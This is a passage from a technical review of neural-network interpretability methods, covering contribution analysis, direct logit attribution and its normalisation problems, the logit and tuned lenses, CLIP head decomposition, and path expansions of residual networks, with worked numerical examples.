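| Middle | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| Smallest | −0.40 | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.06 | 5% | 79% |

The largest component mostly isolates 11, the only pattern that activates the hidden unit. The smallest component, which someone using a scree test would probably discard, separates the answers, with positive scores for 01 and 10 and negative scores for 00 and 11.

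Keeping the other two components would preserve about 95 per cent of the variance, but no straight line on the resulting plot could separate 01 and 10 from 00 and 11. Rotation would not help, because it only turns the axes within the same plane. Using correlations would not help here either, because the variances would be about 1.82, 1.00 and 0.18, and the smallest component would still be the one that separates the answers. Shultz and Elman kept only components with a variance of at least 1.0, so their rule would discard that component too.

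PCA ranks components by how much the contributions vary, but the output depends on the sum of the contributions, so large contributions can dominate the PCA and still mostly cancel in the output. Along the largest component, the two input contributions each rise by 0.33 when the hidden contribution falls by 0.89, and the output changes by only −0.24. Along the smallest component, all three contributions rise together, by 0.63, 0.63 and 0.46, and the output rises by 1.72.

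For a single output, an analyst can correct for this before rotating. If $\lambda_m$ is the variance of component $m$ and $v_{jm}$ is the amount by which contribution $j$ changes for each unit along it, the component supplies

$$\lambda_m\Big(\sum_j v_{jm}\Big)^2$$

of the variance in the output before its final nonlinearity. This is how the last column of the table was obtained from the covariances: the three terms are about 0.05, 0 and 0.20, and they add up to the output's variance of 0.25. Ranking components by this quantity would have put the smallest one at the top.

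The components with little effect on the output are still worth examining. This network solves the problem through cancellation between the inputs and the hidden unit, and the largest component shows this cancellation clearly.

Later methods take the output into account when searching for components. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) starts from the activations $a$ of a layer and a vector $c$ that describes how the model's output responds to them. For centred activations, PCA finds the direction $u$ with the largest average of $(u^\top a)^2$. The paper's method, principal relevant component analysis, instead maximises the average of $(u^\top a)(u^\top c)$. A direction with large variance scores zero if the output does not respond to it. A direction that raises the output on half the examples and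 lowers it equally on the rest also scores zero, because the effects cancel in the average.

The concern about variance persists. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes recent benchmarks in which PCA on activations did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour, but better than some newer methods at locating where a model handles a task.

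### Signals that pass through other units first

Contribution analysis counts only the connections that end at an output. In a cascade-correlation network, inputs and early hidden units also affect the output indirectly by feeding later hidden units, and the analysis does not include this influence in their contributions.

This can even reverse the apparent role of an input. When the input to the exclusive-or network changes from 01 to 11, the direct contribution of $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1, but the output falls from 1 to 0. Switching on $x_1$ also switches on the hidden unit $h$, which contributes −2. In the table, the −2 is listed entirely under $h$, even though $h$ is only a function of the two inputs. A large contribution from a hidden unit does not show that the information originated there. In a deeper network, the unit may mostly be passing on a signal from an earlier one.

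Shultz and Elman, as well as Shultz and colleagues, suggested testing their interpretations by deleting (lesioning) hidden units. If a hidden unit's contributions load on a particular component, deleting the unit should impair whatever that component does. Neither paper reports running this test.

Cutting a single connection into the output would be a weak test, because the analyst can calculate the result in advance by subtracting that connection's contribution from the total. Bullinaria predicts the effect using the ratio of the contribution to the total, including the threshold. If the ratio is above 1, removing the contribution reverses the sign of the total and probably changes the answer. In the exclusive-or network with a threshold of 0.5, the total for input 11 is −0.5 and the hidden unit's ratio is 4, so removing its contribution of −2 would change the total to +1.5.

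In a simple model that Bullinaria describes, every pattern depended on at least one contribution with a ratio above 1 when the network had the minimum number of hidden units, but no pattern did when it had more than about 150. A unit in a large network could therefore load strongly on a component even if deleting its output connection would change none of the network's answers.

Deleting the whole unit is more informative because it also changes every later unit that receives its signal, and the contributions recorded beforehand do not predict those changes.

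### Contributions measured through later layers

One way to include the later layers is to replace the output weight with a gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the sender's activation changes slightly and everything after it responds. For a sender that connects only to the output, the gradient before the final nonlinearity equals the weight, so the contribution stays the same. If the hidden unit in the exclusive-or network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the gradient for $x_1$ at input 11 is $1 - 2 = -1$, so activation times gradient gives $x_1$ a contribution of −1 instead of +1.

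In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to ResNet-50, an image classifier with skip connections. They mainly used Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of steps from a baseline to the actual activations. They calculated how much each channel (a group of units that apply the same filter at different places in the image) contributed to the model's highest logit on each of 50,000 images.

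They then replaced PCA with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each image's contributions from a few recurring patterns. Unlike PCA's components, these patterns did not have to be perpendicular or ranked by variance. They also trained autoencoders on the activations. The patterns in the contributions corresponded more closely to image classes than the patterns in the activations did, especially in the middle layers.

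Melander and colleagues also ran the kind of test that the 1990s papers had proposed. For each class, they found the pattern most correlated with it and removed the channels that featured most strongly in that pattern. Removing channels chosen from contributions disabled the class more effectively than removing those chosen from activations, and required fewer channels. In one example, removing 2 per cent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and had little effect on other classes. Contributions also worked better than activations in a vision transformer, although removing channels was less effective there overall.

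These results support analysing contributions rather than activations, but they don't validate the original PCA, which used different measurements and a different decomposition. Melander and colleagues also used only the positive contributions to find their patterns. In the exclusive-or network, that restriction would discard the hidden unit's contribution of −2 and so miss the cancellation that makes the network work.

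When a skip connection bypasses the measured layer, Integrated Gradients contributions add up only to the change in output caused by moving that layer from its baseline to its actual activations while the skipped signal stays fixed. They therefore omit the skipped signal's own effect. Measuring the full state after the skip connection rejoins the branch includes that effect, but each channel's contribution then mixes the skipped signal with the branch output.

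## Splitting a residual network's output into one term per layer

When a transformer's skip connections pass their input on unchanged, its final state $x_L$ is the embedding $x_0$ plus the sum of the branch outputs $b_i$. An attention layer's output is a sum over parallel parts called heads, so each head can have its own term.

If the network multiplied $x_L$ directly by the unembedding, the logit for token $y$ would be

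$$u_y \cdot x_L = u_y \cdot x_0 + \sum_i u_y \cdot b_i$$

where $u_y$ is that token's unembedding vector. Each term is a contribution, with a whole layer or head as the sender.

Most transformers normalise the final state $x_L$ before computing the output, which complicates the sum. RMSNorm divides $x_L$ by its root mean square, $\rho$, and multiplies each unit by a learned gain, $\gamma$. Multiplying by fixed gains is linear, as is LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean, so both can be applied to each term separately. The division is not linear, because $\rho$ depends on all the terms together.

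The usual remedy is to freeze the scale: run the model, record $\rho$, and treat it as a constant. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) writes out the result for the difference between an answer $y$ and an alternative $y'$:

$$\mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y') = \frac{w \cdot x_0 + \sum_i w \cdot b_i}{\rho}, \qquad w = \gamma \odot (u_y - u_{y'})$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication unit by unit. The equation is exact because $\rho$ is the value the model used. But removing a component would also change $\rho$, so the output would not necessarily lose exactly that component's term.

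Suppose the stream has two units and $w = (1, 0)$, so only the first unit affects the logit difference. Component A adds (3, 0) and component B adds (0, 4). Their sum is (3, 4), so $\rho$ is about 3.54 and the logit difference is 3/3.54, or about 0.85.

| Component | Term with the scale frozen | Change the component makes when the scale can respond |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B | 0 | −0.57 |
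| Sum | 0.85 | 0.28 |

Without B, the logit difference would be 1.41. B adds nothing in the direction of the answer, but it makes the stream longer, so the division shrinks A's signal. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) separates an effect like B's into a part at the original scale, which is zero here, and a part due to rescaling, which accounts for all of the −0.57. The true effects of removal don't add up to the output as the frozen terms do, so an analyst has to choose between terms that sum to the output and terms that measure the effect of removing a layer.

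### Direct logit attribution

Researchers call the frozen-scale version direct logit attribution. The procedure is:

1. Choose a prompt, the answer token and a plausible alternative. The quantity to explain is the difference between their logits at the position where the model makes its prediction.
2. Run the model and record, at that position, the embedding, the output of every head and MLP layer, and the final scale. In a Peri-LN model, record each branch output after its own normalisation, because that is what the branch adds to the stream.
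3. Subtract the alternative's unembedding vector from the answer's and multiply by the gains to get $w$.
4. Take the dot product of $w$ with each recorded output and divide by the scale. If the model uses LayerNorm, first subtract from each output the average of its own entries.
5. Add up the terms, including any constants from biases, and compare the total with the model's actual logit difference. A mismatch beyond rounding error means that a term is missing or the scale is wrong.
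6. Repeat this over many prompts, including some with different correct answers.

The check in step 5 only confirms the arithmetic. It would succeed for any correct list of components, whatever they do.

A logit difference is useful because adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the difference nor the probabilities. It also equals the difference between the tokens' log-probabilities, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out.

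The terms do not add up as probabilities, however. With only two possible tokens and two terms of +2, the first term raises the answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and the second raises it to 0.98. The two terms are equal, but whichever comes first seems to matter almost four times as much. *IG-Lens* (2026) tries to overcome this limitation with a different method.

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it reads from, so the analyst can split it further into one term per position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to compare how much two parts of a prompt contribute directly to the first token of the response. The paper's equations omit normalisation.

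Even a simple task can involve many heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found that 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the answer's margin in a Qwen model, and 46 accounted for 80 per cent. In SmolLM3, it took 8 heads to reach half and 45 to reach 80 per cent. As in contribution analysis, this method credits the component that last wrote the information, even if a different component found it.

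### Testing the frozen scale

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error from freezing the final normalisation's scale in the language model GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each attention head's output from the final state, recomputed the final normalisation, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They compared this change with the head's frozen-scale term on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens.

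On average, the two differed by 49 per cent of the typical size of the true effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 66 per cent. That is a large error for a method often used to rank components. But Baroni and colleagues tested single logits, and the error could be quite different for logit differences, which cancel anything common to both tokens.

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) introduced a way to remove normalisation at a time when the only available language transformers without it were tiny. Baroni and colleagues applied the approach to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the scale in one normalisation layer with a fixed average, trained the model briefly so it could recover, and moved on to the next layer. Removing normalisation from every layer at once damaged the model irreparably.

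In the finished version of GPT-2 Small, the error was exactly zero. This had to happen, since nothing nonlinear remained between the final state and the logits. What the experiment adds is that a language model can work this way. On a filtered set of text, the average prediction loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model of the same size. (On the unfiltered set, GPT-2 XL's average loss exploded to 130 because of a very small number of sequences.)

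A model without normalisation may still not compute everything as the original did. GPT-2 Medium, for example, became overconfident when normalisation was removed. The original model has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer, which have large output weights and affect all the logits about equally. Replacing the activation of any of the top three with its average raised the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without normalisation. Much like component B in the two-unit example, these neurons mostly change the scale, so freezing the scale hides their effect.

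*READ* (2026), a paper on video classifiers, raises a related objection: the frozen-scale method credits components that only lengthen the final state, even though normalisation removes their effect. For example, if a component adds (3, 4) to a stream that already holds (3, 4), the method gives it half of the logit. In the models that *READ* examined, 32 to 44 per cent of the readout direction responded only to length.

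*READ* corrects the terms by using the gradient of the normalised logit in place of $w$. One block typically moved the stream by 24 per cent of its length, and the first block moved it by 97 per cent, so a single gradient at the final state would be a poor approximation. *READ* instead averages the gradient along the straight line from the state before a block to the state after it. These terms account for rescaling but depend on the order of the blocks. In the two-unit example, B's term is −0.57 if B comes after A and 0 if it comes before.

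### When large terms cancel

Even a perfect treatment of the normalisation would not show whether a term reflects evidence for the answer. Suppose direct logit attribution gives these results for a three-layer model:

| Component | Term | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Layer 1 | +3.0 | 3.5 |
| Layer 2 | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| Layer 3 | +1.5 | 2.0 |

Layer 1 appears to contribute most strongly toward the answer and layer 2 most strongly against it. This may be right, since layer 2 may be responding to separate evidence against the answer. In that case, deleting layer 1's output would leave a total of −1.0 and change the model's choice.

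Alternatively, layer 2 may read what layer 1 wrote and add its negative, which frees that part of the stream for other uses. Deleting layer 1's output would then also remove layer 2's −3, and the total would still be 2.0. In this case the two large terms cancel, and all the net support comes from the embedding and layer 3. The table is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires an intervention that lets later layers respond.

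Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented this kind of erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer. To track how much of a component's output $b$ remained in a later state $a$, they computed the projection ratio

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if the output is still fully present and 0 if the state has nothing left in that direction.

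The ratio for L0H2, a head in the first layer, stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads added their outputs, then fell to 0.12. Six of those eight heads consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed about 91 per cent of its output in the median case.

The pattern could have been a coincidence, so Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the signal that the erasing heads copy, but left it in place everywhere else. The ratio after that layer rose from 0.12 to 0.91, showing that the heads were responding to L0H2's output.

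Direct logit attribution gave separate terms for L0H2's output and for the erasing heads' response to it. Over 30 samples of training text, the two sets of terms had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the response cancelled about 61 per cent of L0H2's apparent contribution.

Janiak and colleagues then constructed prompts for which the method would give misleading results. One prompt described something in a cupboard as "either on the top or on the", and the model predicted "bottom". The term for head L0H2 strongly favoured "bottom" over "top". When they gave this head inputs from 300 unrelated texts, its term hardly changed, whereas the terms for four other high-scoring heads changed a lot. L0H2 was evidently not using the prompt to determine the answer.

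The projection ratios are needed as evidence of erasure because the substitution alone doesn't prove it. A constant preference for "bottom" would survive a change of text even if it reached the output intact. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which would cancel a constant term like this one, and checking the results with interventions. They studied one head in one small model and did not establish how common erasure is elsewhere.

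A small term can also mislead, because later layers may depend on it. In the three-layer example, layer 3 may have computed its +1.5 from the embedding, which is credited with only +0.5 for its direct path. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that later attention heads can amplify, cancel or reverse a head's direct effect. A later MLP layer can also turn an output unrelated to the answer's direction into a related one. The paper considers these more serious errors for early heads than the final rescaling, which it assumes is roughly the same for every head at a given step. That assumption is reasonable for ranking the frozen terms, but Baroni and colleagues measured the effect of removing a head, which changes the scale by a different amount for each head.

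### The logit lens

Direct logit attribution examines the terms one at a time. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, reads their partial sum at each depth. It takes the state $h_l$ after layer $l$ and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

This is the output the model would give if every later branch contributed zero. If the scale were held fixed, the readings in the three-layer example would be the running totals 0.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 2.0. In practice, each reading uses the scale of its own state, so the differences between successive readings do not match the terms from direct logit attribution.

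If layer 2 is erasing information, the model did not reach the answer after layer 1 and then reverse it, even though the sequence can look that way. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the lens shows information present at a layer, not what the model will output or what it uses internally.

The lens also assumes a shared basis, in which a direction in the stream has the same meaning at every depth as it has at the unembedding. Skip connections make this plausible, because a layer that adds nothing leaves the stream unchanged, and to rotate the whole stream, a branch would have to cancel the old state and write a new one. But a layer may store information in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output, for a later layer to convert into directions that do.

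In the original GPT-2 models, the readings usually moved fairly steadily toward the final prediction. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, give an example from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. After "Elon Musk was born in", the first token suggesting South Africa to enter the top ten was "Cape" at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. They then edited the model's weights at layer 17 to make it answer "Germany", which ranked first as early as layer 24. The edit gave the desired answer, but apparently by a different route from the model's ordinary knowledge. This is a good use of the lens because comparing two readings of nearly the same model doesn't depend much on what either means in isolation.

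The logit lens worked less well on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some words over others. Its word probabilities, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

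### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues identified two likely causes. Later layers may add a similar vector on every input, which the logit lens replaces with zero. The representation also drifts with depth, partly because a few units with very large variance appear at some layers and not others. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_l$ and vector $c_l$ at each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + c_l)$$

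Training adjusts $A_l$ and $c_l$, with the model frozen, so that the reading matches the model's final output distribution. Using the model's output as the target instead of the correct next token makes the lens less likely to learn facts that the model has not learned.

The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in every model tested, up to 20 billion parameters, and was much less biased. A correction trained for one layer usually worked nearly as well on neighbouring layers, which suggests that the basis changes gradually from layer to layer.

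The tuned lens could predict the model's output well by using information that the model itself doesn't use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the lens and erased each one from the model's own state. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that was important for the lens but not for the model.

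These corrections change what a reading means. Suppose layer 2 always removes what layer 1 writes. A tuned lens after layer 1 could learn to ignore that direction and would give about 0.5 instead of 3.5. This reading is closer to the final output, but it includes a prediction of what later layers will do, so it no longer measures the sum of what earlier layers have added. The analyst needs the partial sum to measure how much support for the answer has accumulated on the skip. The tuned lens is better for measuring how well the current state already predicts the answer.

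Later tests give mixed evidence about whether layers share a basis. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) used a single sparse autoencoder for all the layers of Pythia models, which assumes that a feature has the same direction in every layer. Applying tuned-lens corrections beforehand changed the results only modestly. Features spread over somewhat more layers on individual prompts, but a measure aggregated over many tokens showed less spread. Mismatched bases therefore don't seem to explain most of the differences between layers.

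The lenses do not depend on attention. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) obtained similar layer-by-layer predictions from recurrent language models, which process text one token at a time but have residual blocks, as transformers do.

More recent work has found information that the logit lens misses. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared it with Patchscopes on 8,864 reasoning steps from three models. Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into another run of the model and has the model describe the state's content in words. At middle layers, the two methods agreed on 75.6 per cent of the steps, and on all the others, Patchscopes detected a commitment to an answer and the logit lens did not. By this standard, a commitment that the logit lens detects seems fairly trustworthy, but its failure to detect one is only weak evidence that the model hasn't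 settled on an answer.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream. Some changed the output as intended even though the logit lens could not decode the answer. The study checked for differences of basis with a simplified tuned lens that can only rescale and shift each unit. This lens cannot undo a rotation, so the check tested only part of the assumption that layers share a basis.

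### Decomposing an image model

The same sum applies to vision transformers. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses it on CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. CLIP is trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors, so it can classify an image by finding the class description whose vector is most similar to the image's, without further training on those classes.

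The image vector is a linear projection of a single class token's final state, so it is a sum of one term per layer. Gandelsman and colleagues split each attention term further by head and by image patch. To handle the final normalisation, they froze its scale for each image, folded that scale into the projection, and divided the leftover constant equally among the attention terms.

Replacing all the MLP terms in this sum with their averages over a set of images, without changing the signals between layers, lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Averaging all the attention terms except those of the last four layers also made little difference. Nearly all of the image-specific direct contribution therefore came from the last four attention layers.

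To find out what each head contributed, the researchers searched 3,498 short descriptions for those whose text vectors captured the most variance in the head's output. Some heads, but not all, had a clear theme, such as colour, counting or geographical location. When they restricted each late head of the ViT-L model to its 60 best descriptions and replaced everything else with its average, accuracy was 72.77 per cent, compared with 75.25 per cent for the full model.

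Ranking descriptions by variance has the same weakness as PCA. Removing heads by theme was a better test. The Waterbirds dataset places birds on land or water backgrounds, and models often rely on the background to identify the bird. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the terms of the heads they had labelled as encoding location with their averages, then measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. For comparison, they did the same with ten random heads and kept the best result from five tries.

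| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet, MLP terms averaged | Waterbirds worst group | Worst group, location heads averaged | Worst group, random heads averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

In ViT-L, removing random heads accounted for up to 10 of the 25 points gained, but removing the labelled heads gained more in all three models. The labels were therefore at least partly accurate about what those heads added to the output.

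Splitting the sum by patch instead gave a map of which parts of an image contributed to a given description. On 4,276 images with hand-marked objects, these maps correctly classified 75.2 per cent of pixels as object or background, compared with 70.3 per cent for the best of six other explanation methods.

All of these results concern direct effects, as Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge. The MLP layers could have small terms in the final sum and still be essential, because the late attention heads' input includes the outputs of earlier MLP layers.

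## Expanding a residual network into paths and weighing them by length

Direct logit attribution attributes a signal to the branch that last wrote it to the residual stream. A path expansion is meant to trace the signal back to the input.

A path is a route through the network that takes either the skip or the branch at every block. Each block doubles the number of paths, so a network with $L$ blocks has $2^L$ of them. A path's order is the number of branches it passes through. A network with three blocks has eight paths: one of order zero (which uses only skips), three of order one, three of order two and one of order three. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, each with its own skip, so it has about 16.8 million paths.

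An analyst can measure how much each path contributes to the output's sensitivity to small changes in the input, but generally not how much it contributes to the output itself.

### Why sensitivities split into paths and outputs do not

In an example network with two blocks and a single unit, the first branch computes $f_1(x) = x$ and the second computes $f_2(x) = x^2$. With an input of 1, the first block outputs 1 + 1 = 2. The second branch squares this to get 4, and the final output is 2 + 4 = 6.

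The decomposition by layer gives 1 for the input, 1 for the first branch and 4 for the second. To divide the 4 between paths, the analyst has to separate the contribution of the skipped input from that of the first branch. Squaring each signal separately gives 1 and 1, which leaves 2, the cross term in $(1+1)^2 = 1 + 2 + 1$. This term exists only because the second branch squares the sum of the two signals, so it belongs to neither path alone.

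In general, the output of two blocks is

$$h_2 = x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big)$$

and the last term equals $f_2(x) + f_2(f_1(x))$ only in special cases, such as when $f_2$ is linear. A commenter on the forum post *The residual expansion* made this objection to its claim that a transformer's output is a sum over paths. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, write out the case where the claim holds. If every branch only multiplies its input by a matrix, the output is exactly the sum of $2^L$ paths, each of which applies the matrices of the branches it passes through.

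The Jacobian splits exactly even when the branches are nonlinear. It is a matrix of sensitivities, in which each entry gives the rate at which one output changes when one input changes slightly. The skip passes a change on unmodified and the branch adds its own response, so the Jacobian of block $l$ is $I + J_l$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_l$ is the branch's Jacobian. The chain rule multiplies the blocks together:

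$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_0} = (I + J_L)(I + J_{L-1})\cdots(I + J_1)$$

Each $J_l$ is a fixed matrix once the network has run on a particular input, so the product expands into a sum. For two blocks, the sum is $I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1$, with one term for each of the four paths. In the example, $J_1$ is 1 and $J_2$ is 4, the slope of $x^2$ at 2. The four paths contribute 1, 1, 4 and 4, for a total of 10. Raising the input from 1 to 1.001 raises the output by about 0.010, as expected.

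However, path weights measure how sensitive the output is to the input, not how much each path contributes to the output. A branch that always adds 5 contributes 5 to the output and nothing to the Jacobian. A path's weight can also depend on blocks the path skips, so it doesn't show what would happen without those blocks. The order-one path through the second branch has a weight of 4 because the first block had already raised the state to 2. With the first branch deleted, the same path would have a weight of 2.

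The expansion also covers skips that have their own weights or connect distant layers, as in cascade-correlation networks. Boughammoura (2026), in *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System*, proves that the gradient at any layer is the sum, over all paths from the output to that layer, of the product of the Jacobians along each path. The proof assumes that the activation function is differentiable everywhere, which ReLU is not at zero. In the exclusive-or network with both inputs on, $x_1$ has a direct path worth +1 and a path through the hidden unit worth −2, which add up to the gradient of −1 found earlier. A plain network has only one path of layers between any two points, so its gradient can't be split among paths. A network with five layers and every possible skip between them has eight paths from the last layer back to the first.

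### Adding up paths of the same order

With millions of paths, analysts usually group them by order. Suppose three blocks each have one unit, and every branch has the same sensitivity $J$. The total is $(1+J)^3$, which divides as follows:

| Order | Number of paths | Sum when $J = 0.5$ | Share | Sum when $J = 0.1$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30% | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 44% | 0.3 | 23% |
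| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 22% | 0.03 | 2% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 4% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Total | 8 | 3.375 | | 1.331 | |

In both cases, the order-zero path, which uses only skips, has a larger weight than any other single path. But when $J = 0.5$, the three order-one paths together outweigh it. Its share of the total weight also depends on depth. Keeping $J = 0.1$ but using 24 blocks raises the total to about 9.85, so the order-zero path supplies only about 10 per cent of it.

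Percentages like these make sense only when all the terms have the same sign. If $J = -0.5$, the total is 0.125, which is the sum of 1, −1.5, 0.75 and −0.125. The order-one paths would have a share of −1,200 per cent.

With more than one unit, the terms are matrices, and researchers often summarise the size of each with its Frobenius norm, the $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ in the formula for CKA. This hides cancellation. Suppose a single block has two units, and its branch Jacobian has −1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The skip's matrix has a norm of 1.41 and the branch's has a norm of 1, so by this measure the skip supplies 59 per cent of the total. That figure describes neither unit, because the branch completely cancels the skip for the first and contributes nothing to the second, where the skip supplies everything.

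### Which path lengths carry gradient

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) introduced this view of residual networks in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They studied an image classifier with 110 layers in 54 blocks. More than 95 per cent of its paths pass through 19 to 35 branches, so the typical path is long when all paths are counted equally.

To find out which paths mattered in training, they measured how much gradient reached the input along paths of each length. They ran a batch of images through the whole trained network, then chose $k$ blocks at random for the backward pass. The gradient went only through the residual branch in those blocks and only through the skip connection in the others, so it followed a single path of length $k$. They repeated this 1,000 times for each length.

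The size of the gradient along a path fell roughly exponentially with the number of branches on the path. Multiplying the average size at each path length by the number of paths of that length showed that almost all of the gradient came from paths with 5 to 17 branches, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths.

Veit and colleagues then trained a new network using a random 23 of the 54 blocks for each batch, which centred the path lengths on 11.5. Its error rate was 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 per cent for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training apparently did not need paths with more than 23 branches. But this does not show which paths the original network relied on, and randomly dropping blocks may have affected training in other ways. Veit and colleagues also used results from trained networks with layers deleted to argue that the paths behave like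 an ensemble, a collection of models that depend little on one another.

Multiplying the average gradient size by the number of paths of a given length treats their gradients as if they all pointed in the same direction, but some may cancel. A more recent study instead adds up the matrices before measuring their size.

### The balance between branch and skip

Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, studied networks made of feed-forward blocks, without attention. Each block computes $h_l = h_{l-1} + \beta f(h_{l-1})$, where the number $\beta$ sets the strength of the branch. Many large models simply use $\beta = 1$. Grouping the expanded Jacobian by order gives

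$$I + \beta S_1 + \beta^2 S_2 + \cdots + \beta^L S_L$$

Here $S_k$ is the sum, over every choice of $k$ branches, of the product of their Jacobians, with later blocks on the left. With three blocks, $S_2 = J_2J_1 + J_3J_1 + J_3J_2$.

A network with 48 blocks has about 281 trillion paths, but there is no need to list them. A path of order $k$ through the first $m$ blocks must either skip block $m$ or take its branch, so

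$$S_k^{(m)} = S_k^{(m-1)} + J_m S_{k-1}^{(m-1)}$$

Working through the blocks in order takes roughly 1,200 matrix multiplications. Everett checked the sum against the Jacobian computed in the usual way, and the two matched to within rounding error.

The balance between short and long paths depends on the branch-to-skip ratio at each block:

$$r_l = \frac{\lVert \beta J_l \rVert_F}{\lVert I \rVert_F}$$

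In the scalar example, this ratio is the size of $J$. A path includes this factor once for every branch it takes, so a small change in the ratio has a large effect on long paths.

Everett measured the norm of each order's sum in 48-block Pre-LN networks at initialisation. With $\beta = 1$, order three had the largest norm. When the branches were weakened by reducing $\beta$ to $1/\sqrt{48}$, or about 0.14, order zero, the pure skip path, had the largest. Short paths therefore produced the largest norm in both cases. Everett points out that these norms do not add up to the norm of the whole Jacobian, so they rank the orders but do not give each order's share of the total.

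The position of the normalisation also affects this balance. In a Pre-LN network, the stream grows as branches add to it, and each branch divides its input by the stream's current size. A small change therefore affects a branch less when the stream is large. For a network with ReLU units and standard settings, Everett's formula gives a ratio at block 48 that is about a fifth of the ratio at the first block. A Post-LN network resets the stream's size after every block, which keeps the ratio constant and gives long paths more weight.

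### How random directions affect the count

Random weights also make the paths point in nearly unrelated directions. A sum of $N$ such terms of equal size grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, because much of it cancels. If every block has the same ratio $r$, the sum for order $k$ therefore has a size of roughly

$$\sqrt{\binom{L}{k}}\; r^k$$

relative to the skip. The method used by Veit and colleagues corresponds to the same formula without the square root, and the difference can be large. Suppose a network has 54 blocks and each branch shrinks the gradient to a quarter of its size. Without the square root, the largest contributions come from paths with 10 or 11 branches. With it, the peak is at 3. If gradients along different paths partly cancelled in Veit and colleagues' classifier, the effective paths were even shorter than they reported.

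Training changes the directions, however. Everett compared GPT-2 Small and Medium before and after training by measuring the Jacobians of their MLP branches on a fixed prompt. At initialisation, the sum of these Jacobians was exactly as large as expected if their directions were unrelated. After training, it was 1.78 times that size in GPT-2 Small and 2.23 times in Medium. Perfect alignment would have given 3.26 and 4.59, so the trained branches seem to be partly aligned.

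This alignment favours paths that use branches, but the residual stream also grew faster with depth in the trained models, which weakens the later branches relative to the skip. Because these effects oppose each other and the measurements cover only order-one paths through MLPs, the results do not establish how sensitivity is distributed over path lengths in a trained transformer.

Everett adds that a small gradient does not necessarily have a small effect on what a network learns. In one experiment she cites, the transformers that learned to combine steps instead of memorising answers were those that started with unusually small weights, and therefore weak branches. Layers may still learn to work together even if short paths dominate the gradient at first.

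### An exact expansion for attention-only transformers

Jacobians describe small changes around one input. Elhage and colleagues showed that the logits themselves can also be expanded into paths in a transformer without MLPs, if the attention patterns are held fixed.

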